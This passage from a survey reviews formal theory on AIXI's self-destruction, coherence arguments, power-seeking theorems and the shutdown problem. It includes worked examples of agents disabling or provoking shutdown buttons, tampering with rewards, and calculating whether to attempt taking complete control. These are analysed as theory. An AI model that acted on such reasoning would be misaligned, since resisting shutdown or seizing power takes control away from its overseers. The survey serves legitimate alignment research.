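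Wyeth and Hutter traced their disagreement to how AIXI is defined after a history containing actions it would not have chosen. Usually AIXI takes those actions as given and learns nothing about its environment from the fact that it would have acted differently. Wyeth proposed a version that instead recalculates what it would have done and assumes that it did so. If engineers harmlessly interfere with its hardware, this version sees its intended actions have the wrong effects and learns which physical events cause this. Wyeth proved that it earns as much reward under any computable interference as ordinary AIXI would in an environment that included the interference. The agent could plausibly go on to expect that an anvil dropped on its hardware would interfere permanently, but this part of the argument is informal. It also assumes that the engineers teach the agent before it finds an anvil.

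### Death as missing probability

The mathematics of AIXI already contains something that resembles death. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no general method can weed them out. The probabilities that such an environment $\nu$ gives to the possible next percepts $e$ (observations with their rewards), after history $h$ and action $a$, can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

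$$L_\nu(ha)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid ha).$$

This is reasonable because the agent is a function from histories to actions. If no percept arrives, the agent has no new history to act on, and the interaction is over.

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that a reward maximizer treats the missing probability, which the paper interprets as the chance of death, exactly like the probability of entering a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever it can earn anything by living. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best outcome. If living was worth 0.3, it is now worth −0.7, while dying is still worth 0, so the agent looks for a way to die. Subtracting a constant from every reward normally changes none of an agent's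 choices, but it does here because the reward after death stays at 0.

AIXI does not know its environment, and its evidence about the risk of death is one-sided. Suppose each step carries a 1% risk of death, and compare the true environment with a safe twin that gives the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent. Every step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.99. If the odds begin at 1:1, they are about 1:150 after 500 steps, even though the next step is as dangerous as the first. Only the agent's own death could favor the risky environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment, AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes tends to zero, whatever the real risk.

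Under the same reasoning, AIXI can still be cautious about untested dangers. If one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff, an AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence that jumping is safe, and may go on believing that it would be fatal.

These results refute the simplest version of the anvil argument, that AIXI has no way to represent its own end. AIXI can consider a program in which its percepts stop when the anvil lands and another in which they continue, and both fit the data equally well before the anvil falls. AIXI's choice depends on the weights it gives these programs, which depend on the universal machine. The construction in *Bad Universal Priors* gives one machine for which AIXI follows a policy of dropping the anvil and another for which it follows a policy of leaving it alone. A theorem about what AIXI would do with an anvil must therefore either specify the machine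 or concern a kind of failure that does not depend on it.

### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

In the 2025 LessWrong post *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth reported looking for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as part of its world and finding none. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried to supply one in a paper of the same name. They studied what they call the most obvious way of putting AIXI into the world. Others had usually assumed, without proof, that this approach fails.

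Ordinary AIXI uses programs that take its actions as input and output percepts. *Joint AIXI* uses programs that output the whole history, actions and percepts alike, so the same laws have to explain both. To judge an action, it asks what percept would come next in a history containing that action:

$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)},$$

where $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture over complete histories. A program now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's own choice thus becomes evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

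Joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them exactly describes how it chooses its actions. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about those actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

In their test environment, the action is 0 or 1, and the reward is the same number. Ordinary AIXI learns this whatever the actions are. If the program that copies the action to the reward has a weight of 1/1,000 in AIXI's mixture, the mixture always gives the percepts so far a probability of at least 1/1,000. AIXI can therefore give the correct percept a probability of 0.9 or less at most 65 times, since $0.9^{66}$ is below 1/1,000.

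Joint AIXI lacks this protection, because a program that copies perfectly can still lose weight by failing to predict the actions. In 2011 Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane constructed a sequence of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, yet the probability that the universal mixture gives to the repeats never settles near 1. Wyeth and Hutter treat the odd bits as actions and the even bits as rewards, which gives a series of actions on which joint AIXI fails to learn the copying rule. The product of the probabilities it gives to the rewards it has seen falls to zero.

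*Normalizing* the mixture, which means rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols so that they add up to 1, changes the result. Wyeth and Hutter show that a normalized joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that keeps producing percepts. Its probability for the correct next percept tends to 1, even if an adversary chooses all the actions. They think this is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness, but nobody has settled the question.

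Together, the two theorems show that the original joint AIXI fails in the copying environment because it keeps assigning probability to receiving no percept at all. Rescaling does not change the relative probabilities of the correct and incorrect rewards, so on the actions that defeat the original agent, it must also come to assign negligible probability to the incorrect reward. In the terms used by Martin and colleagues, it learns the rule but never stops expecting to die. Normalization fixes this by making the percept probabilities sum to one, which also removes the agent's built-in way of representing death. A normalized agent can still assign probability to worlds in which an anvil leads to zero reward forever, but not to its percepts ending.

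The failure also depends on Joint AIXI mixing the programs before it extracts predictions about percepts. Wyeth and Hutter mention an alternative that extracts each program's predictions first and then mixes them. This alternative assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI would assign. This bound restores the protection in the copying environment, so predicting one's own actions does not by itself cause the failure.

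### What would settle the claim

Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge a gap in the negative theorem. The theorem shows that joint AIXI fails to learn on some series of actions, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose that series. In the copying environment, an agent that kept choosing 1 would collect full reward and produce a history that the universal mixture learns to predict. More generally, a computable series of actions cannot cause the failure, because the whole history would then be computable. Joint AIXI could still fail, however, because its own choices need not be computable.

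Closing the gap would take a theorem about the actions that joint AIXI chooses. Such a theorem could show that the agent's policy leads it into a bad series in the copying environment or some other simple one, which would confirm that this way of embedding AIXI fails. Alternatively, it could show that the agent's predictions converge along its own path in every environment AIXI considers, including those with randomness. Wyeth and Hutter would like to see this second result, with fast convergence, to match what Hutter proved for ordinary AIXI.

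Neither result would quite address the anvil problem, because the copying environment contains nothing that could damage the agent, and failing to predict a reward is different from destroying one's own computer. A theorem about the anvil problem needs an environment in which the agent's computation takes place and some action disrupts it. It also has to specify which approximation of AIXI runs there, since no computable environment can contain exact AIXI. In 2012, Orseau and Ring proposed a model in which the agent is just a set of bits inside the environment's computation. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of this kind, but doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

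Researchers can also avoid the difficulty by giving AIXI a reflective oracle, which makes it no harder to compute than the environments it considers. There is then no reason to treat its actions as an adversary's. The self-predicting agents of Meulemans and colleagues, described in the previous section, rely on such an oracle. Wyeth and Hutter think this approach is underrated, partly because one such oracle is limit computable. But these agents still have unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how they would value upgrading or losing their own hardware.

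The claim that AIXI would drop an anvil on its own head is therefore open. Critics have shown that AIXI's hypotheses leave out the computer it runs on, but defenders have shown that AIXI can still represent the end of its percepts and could perhaps learn to avoid that outcome. Nobody has proved or disproved the claim for a reasonable universal machine and a world that contains the agent.

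## Must rational agents maximize expected utility and seek power?

Hutter defined AIXI to maximize expected reward. Many writers have claimed that any sufficiently capable agent would also maximize some utility function, because others could exploit it if it did not. They have also claimed that maximizers would seek power under most goals. The theorems they use to support these two claims are correct, but they prove weaker conclusions.

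### When preferences fit a utility function

For the first claim, writers most often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Let $L\succeq M$ mean that the agent likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L\succ M$ that it strictly prefers $L$. The lottery $pL+(1-p)N$ gives $L$ with probability $p$ and $N$ otherwise. There are four axioms:

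- Completeness: for any two lotteries, $L\succeq M$ or $M\succeq L$, or both.
- Transitivity: if $L\succeq M$ and $M\succeq N$, then $L\succeq N$.
- Independence: if $L\succ M$, then $pL+(1-p)N\succ pM+(1-p)N$ for every $N$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $L\succ M\succ N$, then some mixture of $L$ and $N$ is better than $M$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that

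$$L\succeq M\iff\sum_{\omega}L(\omega)\,u(\omega)\ \ge\ \sum_{\omega}M(\omega)\,u(\omega),$$

where $L(\omega)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$. To find the utilities, we can assign 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the agent is indifferent between a bicycle and a 70% chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise, the bicycle has a utility of 0.7. Without completeness, there may be no probability at which the agent is indifferent.

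The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. No utility function fits an agent that violates an axiom, but it takes a separate argument to show that the agent suffers for it. The usual one is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A:

1. The agent starts with A and trades it for C, which it prefers.
2. It trades C for B, which it prefers.
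3. It pays a small fee to trade B for A, which it prefers.

The agent now has A again, but less money. An agent that foresees this might refuse the first trade, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give a money pump that works even against agents with foresight. Levine suggests that competition may gradually eliminate agents with such preferences, leaving agents that look like maximizers.

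### What the cited theorems cover

A money pump argument against cyclic preferences doesn't cover the other ways to violate the axioms. In 2007, Omohundro claimed to derive the whole von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the premise that an agent has no vulnerabilities, and later writers referred to a family of "coherence theorems". According to these writers, an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

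Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, looked up the theorems they cited and found none that establishes this.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit a utility function | They do not concern dominated strategies |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | It does not concern preferences |
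| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs violate the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain | They constrain beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some prior that rules nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

Thornley traces Omohundro's mistake to overlooking completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. If an agent's preferences are complete, ruling out cycles is most of what is needed to rank all the options. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid cycles and still have no overall ranking.

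A critic replied in the comments with a short theorem. The theorem assumes that for every pair of possible worlds there is an amount the agent would pay to move from one to the other. If no series of moves can bring the agent back to where it started at a net loss, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The critic acknowledged that it also assumes completeness, since it assigns an amount to every pair. The critic agreed that no theorem fits Thornley's description, but thought it unreasonable to expect an informal summary of a theorem to list every assumption. They still disagreed about whether writers had made a serious error by leaving completeness out. That depends on whether a capable agent could have incomplete preferences without being worse off.

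### Trading with a gap in one's preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it cannot rank them. If it is indifferent between two pots of \$10, adding a dollar to either pot makes it prefer that pot. In Thornley's example, someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. The person can still pick one if they have to, so always choosing something doesn't show that an agent's preferences are complete.

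Let $A$ be the egg, $A^+$ the egg with the dollar, and $B$ the album. The agent prefers $A^+$ to $A$ but cannot compare $B$ with either. No utility function fits these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, $A$ and $A^+$ would both have the same utility as $B$, even though the agent prefers $A^+$ to $A$.

Now suppose the agent has $A^+$ and may trade it for $B$, and then $B$ for $A$. Neither trade goes against its preferences, so it might make both and end up with $A$ when it could have kept $A^+$. But its preferences don't force it to make either trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has traded $A^+$ for $B$ keeps $B$. That isn't a loss by its own standards, since it does not consider $B$ worse than $A^+$.

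The policy would be little use if it sometimes left the agent with only an option it disliked. Thornley shows that this cannot happen if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options and its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up $X$ and later has to choose between $Y$ and $Z$. It would have given up $X$ only if at least one of these was not worse than $X$. Suppose also that the policy rules out $Y$ for being worse than $X$, and that the agent prefers $Y$ to $Z$. Then, by transitivity, $Z$ is also worse than $X$, so the agent would not have given up $X$.

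If the trades come in the opposite order, an agent needs to do more than remember what it has turned down. If it starts with $A$, it may be able to trade $A$ for $B$, and then $B$ for $A^+$. If it keeps $A$ because it does not prefer $B$, it misses $A^+$. To avoid this, it has to compare whole plans in advance. Keeping $A$ is worse than the plan that ends with $A^+$, so the agent makes the first trade. It may then keep $B$ or trade it for $A^+$.

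Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns this idea into a precise rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent identifies the plans that are acceptable by its current preferences and excludes any that were worse than a plan it had earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proof doesn't require transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The result also holds for uncertain outcomes, although the agent has to work backward from its final choices if the probability of an event can depend on what it plans to do afterward.

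### What Gustafsson says in reply

Gustafsson defends every axiom with a money pump, including completeness. The trade from $A^+$ to $B$ to $A$ isn't enough to defend completeness, because nothing forces the agent to make it. Gustafsson therefore adds a pump that forces a loss, using a principle of caution under which an agent should avoid situations where it could make itself worse off and could not gain. This principle is hard to accept when the agent controls its later choices, because an agent that will certainly refuse $A$ has no reason to avoid the offer.

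Gustafsson also has a chapter against *resolute choice*, following an earlier plan even when it goes against one's present preferences. Thornley's policy is milder, since an agent that refuses $A$ isn't giving up anything it prefers to $B$. An opponent could still object that $A^+$ is no longer available and so shouldn't influence a choice between $A$ and $B$. That objection is about what rationality requires, but the claim about AI is a prediction that advanced agents will have complete preferences, and a designer could build an agent that remembers what it has turned down.

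If completeness fails, the other axioms lose support too, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Incomplete preferences have a drawback even for an agent that never loses money. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proves that when preferences over a rich enough set of options are incomplete, independence conflicts with the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second.

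### A contract between two halves of an agent

John Wentworth once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, but Nate Soares persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them. They picture the agent as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any trade.

| Pizza | John's utility | David's utility |
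|---|---|---|
| Mushroom ($A$) | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni ($A^+$) | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy ($B$) | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. They choose the two probabilities so that anchovy remains as likely as before.

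Suppose that without the contract John and David would end up with mushroom 40% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 20%. If the contract changes this to 30%, 40% and 30%, John's expected utility rises from 1.8 to 1.9 and David's from 2.0 to 2.1. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this kind are unstable, because the agent can do better by rewriting them. They present the argument as a sketch that assumes, among other things, that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan ahead when signing the contract but not when trading.

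In the comments, Thornley's reply focuses on the last assumption. If the agent plans ahead while trading, it can go from mushroom through anchovy to pepperoni without a contract. If it doesn't plan ahead, it never learns that it missed the pepperoni, so it has no reason to change its preferences. The remaining case is a designer or training process that plans ahead on behalf of an agent that doesn't. Thornley accepts that this could make the agent's preferences more complete, but notes that designers could also aim to leave gaps in them.

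Wentworth replied that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley extended the rule to that case by treating an uncertain offer as a lottery. If $B$ brings a 50% chance of a later offer of $A^+$, and the agent would accept that offer with probability $p$, then choosing $B$ is equivalent to choosing a lottery that gives $A^+$ with probability $0.5p$ and $B$ otherwise. The agent can compare this lottery with $A$ as it would any other option. Thornley did concede a separate problem, which is that such an agent would not mind having its gaps filled in. This matters because Thornley proposes to use the gaps to make an agent accept shutdown, as the next section discusses.

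In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth raised a similar worry about Petersen's rule: the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that an agent that picks $B$ from $A$, $A^+$ and $B$ might pick $A^+$ if it faced the same choice again, so its choice doesn't show that it prefers $B$. Wentworth cared more about the preferences that the agent's behavior reveals, since those determine whether it would interfere with a shutdown button.

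Petersen also proves a limit on how far the gaps can close when the agent meets options it had not foreseen. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none from different groups. Then its choice always stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. The theorem assumes transitivity and leaves out chance events.

By the standard used here, the claim that others can exploit any agent that does not maximize expected utility is qualified. The complete class theorem supports a version for agents with complete and transitive preferences, but Petersen's agents are exceptions. We could try to rescue the original claim by letting utility depend on the agent's whole history, including its past refusals. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can do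 this. But then every deterministic policy maximizes some utility function, such as the one that gives 1 to histories in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to all others. The claim would be true of every such agent, so it would not help us predict what any of them will do.

### Why most rewards favor more options

Writers who cite coherence theorems often go on to argue that maximizers will want resources and resist shutdown. This argument needs another premise, since a maximizer can value anything. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied one, now called *instrumental convergence*. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival and resources because they help with so many goals. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues set out to prove a version of this for agents in a finite world.

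Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with doors to three other states. Shutdown and the three states behind the doors are all permanent, and the agent cares only about which of the four it ends up in. We draw their rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so with probability 3/4 the best one is behind a door and the agent avoids shutdown. With 99 doors, the probability would be 99%.

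Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and consider every way of reassigning them to the states, so they do not need to assume independent draws. Four different rewards can be assigned to four states in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on shutdown in 6 of these and behind a door in 18. They say that "most" reward functions favor one option over another if at least as many reassignments favor the first as favor the second, so "most" can mean exactly half.

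They define the power of a state as the average value of the best future it offers, leaving out the reward for being there now:

$$\mathrm{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, $V^*(s)$ is the highest total discounted reward available from there, and the average is over possible reward functions. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

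Larger worlds need a condition that does more than count doors. Each policy that starts in state $s$ visits every state a certain number of times, with later visits discounted. Let $F(s)$ be the set of all such records that would be uniquely best for some reward function. The condition is that $F(s)$ contains a *copy* of $F(s')$, meaning that we can turn every record in $F(s')$ into one in $F(s)$ by swapping the labels of some pairs of states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the two main theorems:

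- If $F(s)$ contains a copy of $F(s')$, then $s$ has at least as much power as $s'$ for most reward functions, at every discount factor.
- If, in addition, the agent can reach the states beyond $s$ and $s'$ only by the actions leading to them, then going to $s$ is optimal at least as often as going to $s'$.

In the example, swapping the labels of shutdown and the state behind one of the doors gives a copy as long as only the final state counts. If the agent discounts the future, the step it spends in the room also counts, and the records no longer match. For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a version of the theorem without discounting.

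### From counting rewards to predicting behavior

The theorem doesn't determine which reward function an agent will have. Suppose the original rewards in the four-state world all lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the designers add a bonus of 1 to the reward for shutdown. Every agent they build will then choose shutdown. Yet for each of these agents, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning its rewards to the four states would make it choose the room. Thorstad calls such facts "motivationally inert", since an agent maximizes its own values, not rearranged versions of them. These facts would matter if a slightly different design or training run could easily have produced one of the rearranged versions, but that needs a separate argument, because training does not shuffle rewards among states at random.

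Thorstad also uses the theorem to argue against its usual application. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it counts sheep. If nine such states replace shutdown in the example, a patient agent with random rewards will choose Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4. Either designers can solve the problem this way, or a sophisticated agent will value all the sheep-counting states alike because it sees that they are much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, so we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

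The theorem is also limited because it covers policies that are optimal for a reward function, and a trained network may be far from optimal. Turner later had reservations about how others used the theorem, and in 2022 he argued, as an earlier section described, that training with reward need not produce a system that seeks reward. Levine adds that a system's goals are especially likely to differ from its reward function when it operates outside its training environment. When they differ, we learn little about the system's goals by counting reward functions.

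Even an agent that seeks power in Turner's sense may not seek power over people. It wants a good position for achieving its goals, which could be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it. Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank to show that an agent may not pursue something just because it would be useful. The money would help most of us with many of our goals, but we also care about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want enough power to disempower humanity and would accept the consequences.

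The philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds some support for a tendency to keep options open, but does not count power among the things that most goals favor. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options available also differs from a tendency to make them as secure as possible, since an agent might avoid destroying its only bridge without guarding it.

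### Which positions give more power?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result than Turner's theorems, which assume that an agent adds up discounted rewards over time. Tarsney assumes only that the agent maximizes expected utility over a finite set of final outcomes and faces a finite tree of choices and chance events. The agent's utility function is random. No outcome is more likely than another to receive a given utility, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the chance that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

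Each position in the tree makes certain lotteries over outcomes available, and Tarsney compares positions by these sets of lotteries.

| One position has more power if its set of lotteries | How likely is a random agent to choose it? |
|---|---|
| Contains the other set and more | More than half the time |
| Contains the other set in its interior, so that it extends the other in every direction | With probability 1 |
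| Contains a copy of the other set, with the outcomes relabeled, and more | At least half the time, and sometimes exactly half |

More money or computing power might let an agent make any outcome it chooses more likely. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent in a weak position can give any one of them a probability of 0.4, leaving 0.3 for each of the others. In a strong position, it can raise the chosen outcome's probability to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the others. The strong position is better whichever outcome the agent likes best, so the agent will accept some risk to reach it.

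The comparison with relabeling is closest to Turner's, and an example of Tarsney's shows how weak it can be. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper lottery and an additional option. But outcome 3 always has probability 1/6, and going up gives outcome 1 its highest probability. An agent therefore goes up exactly when it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which happens half the time, with or without the additional option.

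Gallow objects that if power just means the ability to achieve your ends without giving anything up, it is trivially useful. Tarsney accepts that the first two results are elementary but thinks they explain several familiar claims. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains. An agent that survives could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it.

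These cases are idealized, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that most goals favor can rank every pair of positions. If one position lets an agent cure diseases and another lets it build telescopes, we may have to know its goals to predict which it will choose. These limits qualify the claim that most goals lead an agent to seek power. Whether trained systems will seek power over people remains an open question.

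Tarsney expects power to predict an agent's behavior better when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have every option that other positions offer. Whether the agent seeks that power still depends on how well it expects to do otherwise. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and an attempt to take complete control would succeed with probability 0.9 and otherwise lead to the worst outcome. The attempt then has an expected value of 0.9, so the agent will make it if it expects 0.6 without it, but not if it expects 0.95.

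## Can a utility maximizer accept being switched off?

A utility maximizer with no desire to survive may still resist shutdown, because it can usually do more for its goal while it is running. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if ...". In a 2008 passage quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Omohundro warned that a chess-playing robot "will resist being turned off" unless its designers take special precautions. His claim is about default behavior. A stronger claim is that no precaution can work, because every utility maximizer has a reason to resist.

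Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for a precaution that would work. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its operators try to correct it, and they studied a crude form of correction, a button that shuts the agent down. They wanted a utility function that meets five requirements:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
- No prevention: it has no incentive to stop people from pressing the button.
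- No provocation: it has no incentive to press the button itself or get others to press it.
- Inheritance: any helpers or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Usefulness: otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

### Paying an agent to shut down

Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if it continues and 0 if it is shut down. The operators will press the shutdown button with probability 0.2, and disabling the button lowers the agent's utility by 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of $0.8\times10=8$ and disabling it has $10-1=9$, so the agent disables it.

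The designers could give the agent a reward of $c$ for shutting down. Leaving the button alone is then worth $8+0.2c$, which reaches 9, the value of disabling the button, when $c$ is 5. But if the agent can also get itself shut down by giving up 1 unit of utility, doing so is worth $c-1$, which is better once $c$ exceeds 11.25. Any reward between 5 and 11.25 removes both incentives. If interfering uses up only 0.01 units, the reward has to be between 9.95 and about 10.01. Soares and colleagues prove the general version for an agent that can change the chance of a press by giving up some utility. A low enough reward makes the agent prevent the press, and a high enough one makes it provoke the press. An agent that wants the reward but can't reach the button might do harm on purpose so that its operators press it.

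*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) accepts this and drops the requirement that an agent not provoke its own shutdown. It proposes an agent whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control and reached its own off button, it would press the button instead of harming anyone.

Giving the agent exactly 10 when the button is pressed removes its incentives to cause or prevent a press, however easy it is to interfere, because it also gets 10 when nobody presses the button. But it still gets 10 if the button is broken, so it would not give up even 0.01 to repair it.

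The right payment also changes with the agent's prospects. An agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it did the day before. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making an AI indifferent to such an event, and Soares and colleagues studied a version that adjusts the payment automatically. Let $U_N$ be the utility function for the normal goal, $U_S$ one that rewards shutting down properly, and $a$ the agent's action before anyone decides about the button. The agent gets $U_N$ if nobody presses and $U_S+f(a)$ if someone does, where

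$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press},a].$$

After a press, $f(a)$ is a constant, so the agent maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down. Before a press, the correction makes the agent's expected utility the same whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button.

An agent that maximizes expected utility given that its shutdown button is not pressed fails in two ways. First, suppose it writes software for construction machines, and making them stop on command takes a little extra work. That work has no value if nobody presses the button, so the agent skips it, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. Second, suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button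 on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the expected utility given no press is 10, so the agent builds the arm as if pressing the button could prevent tails.

Soares and colleagues proved these failures only for one way of combining the two utility functions, not for every utility function. They knew of no solution and wrote that perhaps no simple combination of this form would work. They thought a different kind of counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, but expected the machinery problem to be harder because it comes from the compensation itself.

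### What the impossibility results assume

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone or make it more or less likely to be pressed. The theorems also cover agents that are not expected utility maximizers.

| Subject | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on a preference | The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on what else is available. It prefers better chances of what it prefers, and moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it. It looks one step ahead and does not mind interfering with the button as such | If it prefers that the button stay unpressed, it tries to prevent a press. If it prefers a press, it tries to cause one |
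| Having a preference | Its preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is available | If it has no preference between two options, anything better than one of them is also better than the other |
| Paying for a preference | The same, and the agent judges a history only by its utility at each step and the time of shutdown. It is patient enough to give up some utility now for more later | In some cases it will give up utility early on to prevent or cause a later press |

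The result about acting is close to the claim that agents do what they prefer. The result about having a preference adds more, because it shows how rarely an agent can be neutral about the button. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long history. Among histories of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short history with a long one. Each short history can tie with at most one long history, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

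A more patient agent would give up more to avoid being switched off. Suppose the agent would give up discovering 50 facts at the first step to discover 101 at the second, and a step without discoveries makes no difference to it. It would then also give up the 50 facts to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. A less patient agent would give up less to interfere, but it would also be less useful.

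Designers could instead train the agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident in the result, because the agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or a large enough gain might outweigh its dislike. This argument is about training and does not follow from the theorems.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, states an impossibility result for agents that maximize a single discounted reward. It concerns environments with three features:

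1. Switching off gives a reward of 0 forever.
2. A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
3. Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

According to the proposition, no single reward function meets all five requirements across all such environments. A patient agent will tamper for the reasons given in the section on reward tampering, and it gets more reward from staying in a catastrophe than from switching off.

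The proposition depends heavily on its premises. It fixes the reward for shutdown at 0, which excludes the reward of 10 that removed the incentive to disable the button. It also assumes that the agent values the altered rewards, but an agent that judges the future by its current reward function would not. The proposition therefore rules out only the utility maximizers that Nayebi calls "naive".

### Uncertainty about what people want

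*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that utility is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 0.8 probability of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.2 probability of being worth −20, and the human knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of $8-4=4$, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide has an expected value of $8+0=8$, because the human will stop the action if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Unlike the agent that gets 10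 for shutting down, this robot has a reason to keep its switch working.

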